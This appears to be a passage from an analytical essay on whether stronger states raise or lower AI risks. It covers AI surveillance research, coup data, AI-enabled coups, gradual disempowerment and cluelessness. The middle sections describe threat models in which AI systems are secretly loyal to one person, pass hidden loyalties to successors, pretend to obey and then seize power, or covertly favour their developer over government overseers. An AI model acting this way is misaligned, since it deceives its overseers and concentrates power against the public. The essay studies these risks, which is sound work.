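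The American record also suggests that competence doesn't determine how careful a military is. The Pentagon's 2023 update to its autonomous weapons policy still required senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Three years later Hegseth was treating testing as a possible obstacle. The department's general abilities can't have changed much in that time, so the change probably came from its leaders' priorities. Those leaders have been building up its ability to buy and deploy AI while cutting its independent testing staff. Under those priorities, a more competent Pentagon would probably deploy AI faster without making it correspondingly safer.

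## Whether AI surveillance strengthens rulers

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The state had to recruit all of them and keep them loyal. If AI can do the same work with far fewer people, someone who already controls a capable state could become harder to remove.

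Surveillance helps rulers find their opponents. In 2019, cameras in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). Surveillance also discourages protest, because people who expect a camera to recognise them may stay home, even if the camera is broken. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

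AI can also replace some of the people a ruler would otherwise depend on. Informers can lie, and police can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces stood back and let about 70,000 protesters march. AI cameras remove the risk that a human watcher will sympathize with protesters, but people still have to make the arrests. Iran's government still needed men who were willing to shoot. It had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, yet millions of people joined an uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

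One Chinese police contract from 2018 called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Surveillance on this scale requires a capable state, because the state must have photographs and identity records to compare the faces with, and officers to follow up the matches.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether police buy facial recognition to control unrest and whether it works. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Many were fairly mild, since they included public demands and threats of boycotts as well as protests. The team then searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 purchases by police and other security agencies from 7,837 facial recognition companies.

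Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a large city or district) rose by one standard deviation, or 18 incidents, its security agencies' AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. The result held after adjusting for local income, population and government revenue.

Something else, such as rapid growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest. Thunder may keep protesters at home, and a storm may cause hardship that brings them out, but neither should directly make the police buy software. Weather alone predicted little, so the analysis relied mainly on local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.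 This is probably too high, because the method splits the data at random and the median result from 100 splits was 0.24. The result still supports the view that unrest causes the purchases.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. We would expect both changes if software were replacing patrols.

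It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the researchers as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect". Certain weather usually brings unrest, so they tested whether it had a smaller effect in places that already had a lot of police AI. In places with an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation change towards such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In places with one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras and AI together reduced it by about 60%.

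This result is less certain than the effect of unrest on purchases. It was significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis and only at the 10% level in the others. When the weather was average, prefectures with more cameras and AI together had more unrest, perhaps because police had bought the most equipment where unrest was already growing. By the study's estimates, the combination reduced unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to unrest than average.

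AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had little effect on unrest. This suggests that police AI itself helped suppress protest, rather than a local government's general ability to adopt technology. But the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that police AI and other public-sector AI had different effects.

The purchases also helped the companies. Those whose first government contract came from a security agency after unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to export than similar companies with other government contracts. Security contracts gave them money and access to government data such as video from street cameras. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that rival companies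 suffered, though they did not study whether other fields of AI did.

The paper "AI-tocracy" is named after a loop in which a government buys AI to control people and its purchases improve the AI. It does not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that the country's AI industry depends mainly on repression. The loop may be weaker for today's language models, which learn largely from text that companies can collect without help from the police.

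### Language models and censorship

China's automated censorship now reaches private conversations, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026). Law gives an example from September 2025, when a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. A user of the Chinese messaging service WeChat sent a colleague a joke about it, but the colleague never received the message.

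*The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI carries out much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper to obey the rules. Commercial language models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because such small markets offer little profit, so the Chinese state is paying for better ones to monitor what minorities say. A state with less money or fewer engineers could not easily do that.

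However, weaker states may not have to build their own systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how ordinary language models can already classify text, map social networks and write code, all of which surveillance systems need. It cites reports that Russia has used automated text detection to find people who share banned material, and that Iranian agencies have used similar tools to estimate public opinion.

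Repression can also make these systems less accurate. People who fear punishment censor themselves or use code words, so the software has fewer examples of open dissent to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when rulers need it most. Training on posts from freer countries can help, but Law notes that these posts often lack the slang and puns people use inside China. Companies still employ human censors for this reason. Ryan and colleagues found over 100 job advertisements for human censors, but expect the need for them to shrink.

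Officials add their own errors, some by exaggerating threats to look vigilant and others by hiding unrest to look competent. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that biased software will do more damage in autocracies because fewer people can openly criticise its mistakes. Saddam Hussein had the same problem with his nuclear scientists. Software could make it worse by making false reports look precise.

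### Searching for rare opponents

Even accurate software cannot easily pick out a few dissidents among millions of people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the government and that a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be threats. The police could flag fewer innocent people by raising the threshold for suspicion, but they would then miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think that better AI can never remove it.

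Some trade-off will remain, but it could become much less severe. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would leave about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people flagged. The checks would not be fully independent if both used the same distorted data, but AI agents could review thousands of files that once overwhelmed human analysts. A ruler may also be willing to harass many innocent people, so the trade-off is most serious for a government that worries about a backlash.

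China's health codes show how such a backlash can build. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the COVID restrictions. The government detained some of the protesters, but it also lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance did not prevent the protests or the policy reversal, but the government stayed in power.

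### Exports to other governments

The same team of economists later collected data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). China made the most sales, 250, followed by the United States with 215. After allowing for its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such pattern.

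Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal by 7 to 10 percentage points, although the lowest estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Mature democracies did not react to unrest in this way.

Among the less democratic countries, election quality declined in those that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more control bought the technology and weakened elections at the same time, and they do not conclude that the AI caused the decline. Purchases of American AI were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate was less precise, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's nationality.

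Only one of the 21 less democratic countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought the least. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. The figures are a reason to worry, but they do not show that surveillance AI keeps autocrats in power.

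### Whether capable states use less violence

Most cross-national research on state capacity and repression predates AI surveillance. The political scientist Neil Englehart found in 2009 that weak states tend to have worse records on killings, torture and similar abuses, partly because they can't control their own soldiers and police. Christian Davenport has found that democracies generally repress less than autocracies, although armed conflict weakens the difference. These findings suggest that capable democracies have better records, but they don't show that a more capable autocracy leaves its people freer.

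Better information seems to make repression more selective. Anita Gohdes studied killings in Syria's civil war and found that the government's violence was more targeted where people had internet access than where access was limited. In a 2021 article, Xu Xu reported that after Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance, their governments arrested more activists, spent more on security and provided fewer public services. He argues that a government that knows who its opponents are has less need to keep everyone else content.

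A fall in violence can therefore hide an increase in control. Suppose, as an invented example, that a protest movement has five organisers. Police who don't know their names might beat and arrest 500 people to stop it, while police with good surveillance might quietly arrest five. Both governments would have stopped the movement, but the second would have a much better record on violence. If fear of cameras kept the five from organising at all, there would be no arrests.

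### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies use a lot of surveillance technology. In the export data, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 purchases each, compared with 8.5 for other countries, probably in part because they are richer. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality when mature democracies bought Chinese AI during unrest. Many purchases have ordinary purposes. For example, Brazil bought Israeli software that helped its police seize drug smugglers' assets.

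But elections can stay fair while police abuse their powers over particular groups. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the platform that police use in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. They found many of the same features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, such as police access to other agencies' records and staff who ignored the rules on human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly. The study covers only six chosen systems and treats them as comparable despite huge differences in scale, so it can't show how often such features lead to abuse. The consequences have been far worse in Xinjiang, where, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*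 describes, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghurs.

Courts sometimes enforce limits on AI surveillance, and these limits worked best where the government already accepted that judges could overrule it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police changed their rules and later resumed using it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Glukhin, the Moscow protester, finding that facial recognition without strict safeguards had violated his privacy. Russia had already stopped recognising the court's authority, so the judgment probably matters more in countries that still do.

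### How long surveillance could keep a ruler in power

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, partly by giving states more power over their citizens. One such catastrophe would be a permanent tyranny. Nobody has shown that AI surveillance has made any regime permanent. The Chinese data cover less than a decade under a party that has ruled since 1949, and the export data cover 14 years.

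A regime would need much more than a reduction in protests to become permanent. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 37%, which would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but it would still probably fall within the century. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would need to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07%.

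Rulers also face dangers that have little to do with protesters, such as defeat in war, illness and disputes over succession. Since the Second World War, most dictators who lost power by force lost it to insiders rather than crowds. Street cameras do little to protect a ruler from plots by generals or ministers, though AI that monitored or replaced officials might help.

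## Whether stronger states make seizures of power easier

Generals and ministers can bring down a ruler because the ruler can't govern without them. People who plot against a ruler also depend on others. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed in three days.

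Refusal also matters in rich, well-run democracies. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

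Every extra person a plot needs might refuse or inform. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) give the expected value of a coup to a plotter as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the payoff from success and *C* is the (negative) payoff from failure. A coup is worth attempting if this is better than doing nothing.

Suppose that a successful coup is worth 10 to the plotters, a failed one −20 and doing nothing 0. The coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of informing, and the plot succeeds whenever nobody does, a plot with 20 accomplices succeeds about 36% of the time and a plot with three succeeds about 86% of the time. A technology that let three people do the work of 20 would therefore make this coup worth attempting.

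### AI that takes one person's orders

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could become such a technology. They mean AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots, and such systems were well beyond the AI of April 2025, though many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

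The most direct danger is that a leader replaces people, who can refuse orders, with AI systems that won't. A country facing a hostile rival might hurry to buy robot soldiers and train them to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because presidents often command the armed forces and it seems reasonable for military machines to obey them. It is also hard to write rules for a constitutional crisis, in which a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

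An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims in experiments, but Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. The worry is about later systems, because inspectors might miss a hidden loyalty if a company's AI were much better than the AI they used. A system that helped to build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them. Company leaders would have the best opportunity to arrange this, since they control how their companies build AI.

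A small group could also gain an advantage by having sole access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, those months could produce an enormous lead, and fewer employees would be there to notice how good the systems were. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Anyone who hires that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, but someone with a comparable AI workforce would not need to.

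Better alignment would not remove these dangers, because a perfectly obedient AI system could obey a usurper. If the system were only pretending to obey, the usurper might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

### Presidents, officers and company leaders

The people whom Forethought worries about most start with different advantages.

| Who | What they already control | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
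| Heads of state | Legal authority over the army and civil service | Staff and soldiers who never refuse |
| Military officers | Weapons and military networks | Less need for loyal troops |
| Company leaders | The most capable AI systems | Hidden influence over systems that governments buy, or a private force |

Coup plotters would not have to defeat the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, because the plotters kept other units from intervening. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who controlled it could use it to tell them all that the coup had already succeeded.

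A head of state might be able to seize power without force. Elected leaders sometimes dismantle the checks on their power step by step, which political scientists call backsliding. Forethought lists greater state capacity as one way AI could help them do this. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose 100,000 businesses break some minor rule and inspectors can investigate 1,000 a year. A president who wanted to punish 500 critics would need half of the inspectors' time that year, and the inspectors would notice. If AI could investigate all 100,000, the president would only have to choose which ones to prosecute.

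This is a real downside of state competence. It can happen without robots or superhuman AI, but only if prosecutors and judges go along with the president or software has replaced them.

### Capacity and personal control

A capable state differs from one controlled by a single person because it does what its laws and lawful leaders decide, not whatever that person wants. The following invented figures illustrate how large the difference can be.

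| Government | Lawful orders that staff carry out | Unlawful orders that staff carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 30% |
| Capable, with independent officials | 95% | 5% |
| Automated and loyal to the president | 99% | 99% |

Making the weak government capable makes it much more useful and harder to misuse. Automating the capable government adds four percentage points of useful obedience but removes nearly all resistance to a coup. Both changes increase state capacity, so an increase in capacity alone doesn't show whether coups become easier.

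Automated forces help a usurper most when they answer to one person. If orders still pass through many human officers, each controlling a small group of machines, a usurper still needs those officers' cooperation. Requiring several people to approve an order has a similar effect. Suppose three officials must approve any use of armed robots inside the country, and each would approve an illegal use 20% of the time. If they decide independently, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. But if the president can appoint all three, most of this protection disappears. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring scattered drone programmes under one officer, so its effect on the risk of a seizure of power depends largely on how many people can still refuse an order.

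A single national AI project is probably the most dangerous addition to a state's capabilities. When several developers have similar abilities, one developer's AI can check another's. If one project were far ahead, only its own AI would be good enough to inspect its systems, and that AI might share any hidden loyalty they had. The project would also face no competition pushing it to share its best systems, and a single flaw could affect the whole government. Forethought acknowledges that centralising could reduce racing, fund more safety work and make theft harder. It recommends avoiding a single project unless reducing other risks requires one.

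Independent courts and a legislature with its own experts also make a state more capable, but they make it harder to seize power. A court can declare an order illegal, which gives soldiers and officials (or AI trained to follow the law) a clear reason to refuse it. Legislators with technical staff could find out that the president's advisers had far better AI than anyone else and cut off the funding, but the same staff would provide no such protection if they worked only for the president.

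Forethought also puts some trust in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this protection is weaker than it sounds, since the government could still threaten the company and turn to a competitor.

### Where coups have happened

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They count 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days.

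| Region | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coup attempts became less common after the 1960s but have not stopped. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that an updated version of the data records 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024.

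A reader might conclude from the map that poverty and dictatorship cause coups. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Researchers disagreed about which factors to include, so the team ran more than three million regressions with different combinations. They called a factor robust if at least 90% of the estimated distribution of its effect lay on one side of zero.

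Neither income per head nor democracy passed Gassebner and colleagues' strict test. Nor did the characteristics of the military, including measures rulers take to prevent coups, such as splitting the army into rival units. Slow economic growth, strikes, purges, government crises and repression went with more coups. Countries with secure property rights and democratic neighbours had fewer. Gassebner and colleagues note that these results are correlations and that a factor can matter even if it fails the test. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a stronger army by itself makes coups more likely.

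In *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, Slater, Smith and Nair studied 139 countries between 1972 and 2007 to test the theory that the rich overthrow democracies to avoid redistribution. They concluded that recent democratic breakdowns come from weak states, not class conflict. A V-Dem policy brief also reports that administrative capacity is among the most robust predictors of whether democracies last.

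The kind of state capacity seems to matter. *State First* (2020) reports that impartial officials help democracies survive and deepen, while the capacity to control territory has no robust effect on either. This distinction is close to the one between the capable government and the obedient one in the invented figures above. It suggests that reformers who want to protect democracy should care more about how officials get and keep their jobs than about how much territory the police can control.

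In autocracies, a stronger state can entrench the ruler while making the regime less stable. *The Double-Edged Sword* (Andersson and Teorell, 2025) finds that rulers of stronger autocratic states stay in office longer because rivals are less able to remove them by force. But those states are also more likely to become democracies. Andersson and Teorell argue that this is because rivals who can't win a coup start to support democracy instead.

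For AI, the largest gap in this evidence is that most coup data leave out leaders who overthrow their own constitutions. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such "self-coups" from their list of possible cases because the sitting leader was not the target. Yoon's attempt in 2024 would not count either. If the main danger is a president who already controls a capable state, we can't use these data to estimate how common it is. The data also contain no case in which a company used superior AI against a government, since nobody has had the means to try.

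### When machines take the orders

All of this evidence comes from countries whose armies consist of people. Some of it should still apply if armies are automated. A stagnant economy would still help plotters organise and raise their hopes of winning, and insecure property would still make power more profitable. In Gassebner and colleagues' formula, a stagnant economy affects the chance of success and insecure property affects the payoff. Automation would also change the chance of success, possibly far more than anything in the historical data.

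The rarity of coups in mature democracies is the least safe part of the historical record to extrapolate. According to Forethought, soldiers in those countries stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If that explains why coups are rare there, replacing the soldiers with automated systems would remove the protection. A rich country with a long democratic history could then be more exposed than a poor one, because it could afford to automate its army first.

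Human refusal also protects people outside the country. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, although he could not be sure it was one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for this kind of disobedience, and suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that even their enemies keep humans in command. Americans and Chinese would then each have a reason to care whether the other country's soldiers can refuse an order.

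People may not always be a better safeguard than AI systems. In hundreds of coup attempts, enough soldiers cooperated for the plotters to openly try to seize power, and about half of those attempts succeeded. A well-designed AI system might refuse illegal orders more reliably than a conscript who is afraid for himself and his family.

Copies of one AI system tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If the commanders decide independently, all 20 obey only about 1% of the time. If 20 copies of a single model replace them, and the model has an 80% chance of obeying, all 20 obey 80% of the time. Real commanders influence each other, so the difference would be smaller in practice. Using models from several developers would restore some of the independence.

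### States that stop needing their citizens

Citizens can lose control of a state even if nobody seizes it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their people partly because citizens vote, protest and sue, and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could reduce that need without anyone breaking a law.

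States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that could live on oil revenue, as in the so-called rentier states, depended less on taxpayers and could buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI did most of the work in an economy, governments could live on the profits of its owners in the same way.

Workers could lose bargaining power if governments came to rely on AI companies for most of their revenue. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from AI companies, a strike that stops half of all human work costs it 40% of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs it 10%. The second government could ignore the strikers for much longer, especially if AI also kept the power stations and the police running.

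Kulveit and colleagues think that competition would push governments to replace people with AI. A country that kept people in charge of its army and economy might fall behind one that did not. Automation would also save money, and AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own. The result might look excellent at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, and it would be an improvement by most measures of state capacity. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain them, and the government could predict and block most of the ways citizens might object. In the worst case, the state would stop protecting even people's basic needs.

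An obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, could make this worse. People could then live without jobs, but they would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues see this as moving the problem from the economy to the government. But people who lost their jobs would have even less power without such an income, so the remedy may still be better than nothing.

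Economic usefulness may not matter this much. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it discovered oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it remains one. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, but they are not conclusive. Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, pensioners live among younger relatives who also vote, and there has never been a society in which hardly anyone was needed.

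This danger makes the historical record of capable states less reassuring. Impartial officials seem to protect democracy, but a government may find it cheaper to replace them with AI. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the state would then gain strength while society lost it, and the country could leave the narrow corridor even if no general or president had decided to take it out.

### Companies stronger than governments

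Keeping the state weak is a poor defence against seizures of power, because someone else may overpower it. In 1757 the East India Company's private army defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, and within a decade the company was collecting the province's taxes. The much stronger British state took over the company's Indian territories in 1858.

No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. Advanced AI could change this if one developer got far ahead and became the main supplier of labour as well as software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes a deliberate takeover from a drift in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical work, so that power passes to whoever controls it. This drift can happen without anyone intending to seize power, because an agency that can't do its job without a supplier, or judge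 the supplier's advice, will tend to do what the supplier suggests.

80,000 Hours describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The American government fears China and merges the country's AI projects into one, under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and also provides the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Apex's systems are secretly favouring the company, but nobody else has AI good enough to prove it.

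On paper, the government in this story has become much more capable, because it directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. But it depends for this on the company it is supposed to control, so the company gains more than the state does. A measure of state capacity that counts only what a government can get done, and not who could stop it, would miss this dependence. The story also fits Vaintrob's warning that agencies without their own experts have to trust the companies they regulate.

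Forethought's report describes a more violent version. A company automates its own staff, builds factories and robots, and grows so rich that the government tries to break it up. Its chief executive then uses the factories to make weapons and takes over the country. A government with inspectors who understood the factories could intervene much earlier, while it was still stronger than the company. A generally more competent state would clearly help in this case, provided that the inspectors worked for the public and not for a president who also wanted to seize power.

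### Doubts about extreme concentration

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, yet it calls many of the routes to it speculative and lists several objections, including that power may stay spread out. AI might turn out to be less powerful than people expect, or AI research might not speed itself up enough to give anyone a lasting lead. Voters, courts, journalists and rival companies would resist losing power. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on its owner. Several companies are still close competitors, which supports this objection, but we can infer little from a close race in 2026 about what would happen if one of them fully automated its research.

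Some concentration of power could reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, a world with one dominant country would have no great-power wars, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours replies that the contest to become the dominant power could itself be reckless, and that regulation, treaties and technical work might reduce these dangers without a dictator. It doesn't claim to know whether concentration would help or hurt on balance. It seems right about the contest, because a government that expects the winner to rule permanently has a much stronger reason to cut corners or attack first.

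Others hope that even a world run by a few people could be pleasant. AI might make everyone rich, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to jail critics. The people in charge might also mean well. 80,000 Hours does not find this very persuasive, because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits and nobody could correct their mistakes. Secure rulers may also have less reason to be generous, since they would not need to make concessions to stay in power.

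The forces concentrating power may be too strong to stop, particularly if one developer gains an overwhelming lead. 80,000 Hours thinks it is too early to give up, partly because nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a small group took control. But this shared interest helps only if people notice what is happening in time, and those with the best AI would be well placed to hide it.

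Attempts to prevent a takeover could make one more likely. Publicising the danger might prompt ambitious people to consider seizing power, or persuade them to try first because they think others are about to. Protection against one group can also strengthen another, since officials with enough power to stop a company's coup may have enough to carry out their own.

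## Whether to strengthen states when the overall effect is uncertain

Suppose a donor can pay for a reform that would make the American government more competent at everything it does. Officials would probably become better at catching dangerous AI systems and stopping bioterrorists. They would also become better at racing China, and a future usurper would control a more capable state. The donor might conclude that nobody can tell whether the overall effect would be good or bad. Philosophers have asked what this kind of cluelessness is and whether a reasonable person should accept it.

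### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. The simple kind comes from side effects that are as likely to be good as bad. Helping an old woman across the road delays her and several other people by a few seconds. The delays change when some couples conceive, and therefore which children they have, and one of those children may become a murderous dictator. But walking past the old woman is equally likely to produce a dictator. Greaves argues that every such possibility has an exact counterpart for the other choice, so these effects cancel out in the expected value and the benefit to the old woman determines which choice is better.

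Complex cluelessness arises in a choice between acts A and B when there are some reasons to think that A's hidden consequences would tend to be much better, other reasons to think that B's would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children, but this also affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. The arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it isn't, so a donor can't assume that they cancel out.

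State capacity looks like the complex kind of uncertainty. There is reason to expect stronger states to reduce misuse, because they can better police dangerous technologies. But the Soviet germ warfare programme is a reason to expect that they would also build more dangerous weapons and hide them better. There is no agreed scale for comparing these effects.

Greaves notes that decisions to go to war, or to raise taxes for schools, have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. She suggests either that would-be altruists worry too much or that her three conditions don't fully explain their worry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, cluelessness would also affect the choice to help the old woman, and would not be a special reason against strengthening states.

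### An invented calculation

The overall effect can be uncertain even if everyone agrees on the direction of each separate effect. The invented figures below show how a general improvement in one powerful state might change the risk of each catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Risk | Most favourable | Middle | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | −2.0 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Misuse | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
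| War | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Tyranny | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Total | −2.0 | −0.35 | +1.3 |

The totals treat all four catastrophes as equally bad. If lasting tyranny is twice as bad as the others, the middle total becomes +0.15. If war is half as bad as the others, because more people would survive to rebuild, it becomes −0.65. People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to fund the reform. The table may also be too favourable to capable states. If faster racing cancelled out the entire reduction in the risk of losing control, the total would be zero in the most favourable column and positive in the other two.

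Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person facing such ranges should keep a set of probability estimates instead of settling on one, and considers different rules for acting on that set. A permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative does better on every estimate, so the donor may fund the reform or leave it alone. A strict rule allows an act only if no alternative does better on any estimate, so it forbids both choices. Greaves thinks neither rule captures what is troubling about these decisions, and tentatively prefers a view on which there is no definite answer about which choice is allowed.

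In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that the permissive rule is plausible but hard to reconcile with many priorities effective altruists have proposed. The claim that better government is a safe bet would also be hard to reconcile with that rule.

A recent forum post, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), reaches a more sweeping conclusion than Greaves or Mogensen. To prefer one act to another for everyone's sake, a person would need grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would rate that act higher. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to give anyone such grounds for any pair of acts, partly because some important consequences have not occurred to anyone. On this view, the table is missing rows for those consequences, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

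DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. A donor who accepted his argument could support independent courts because defendants deserve fair trials, but not because courts improve the far future.

### Acting on a best estimate

One reply is that the donor should go with her best estimate, however shaky it is. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes a person's estimates in these cases as fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change them. A fragile estimate still shows which choice looks better now, and its fragility is a reason to investigate further.

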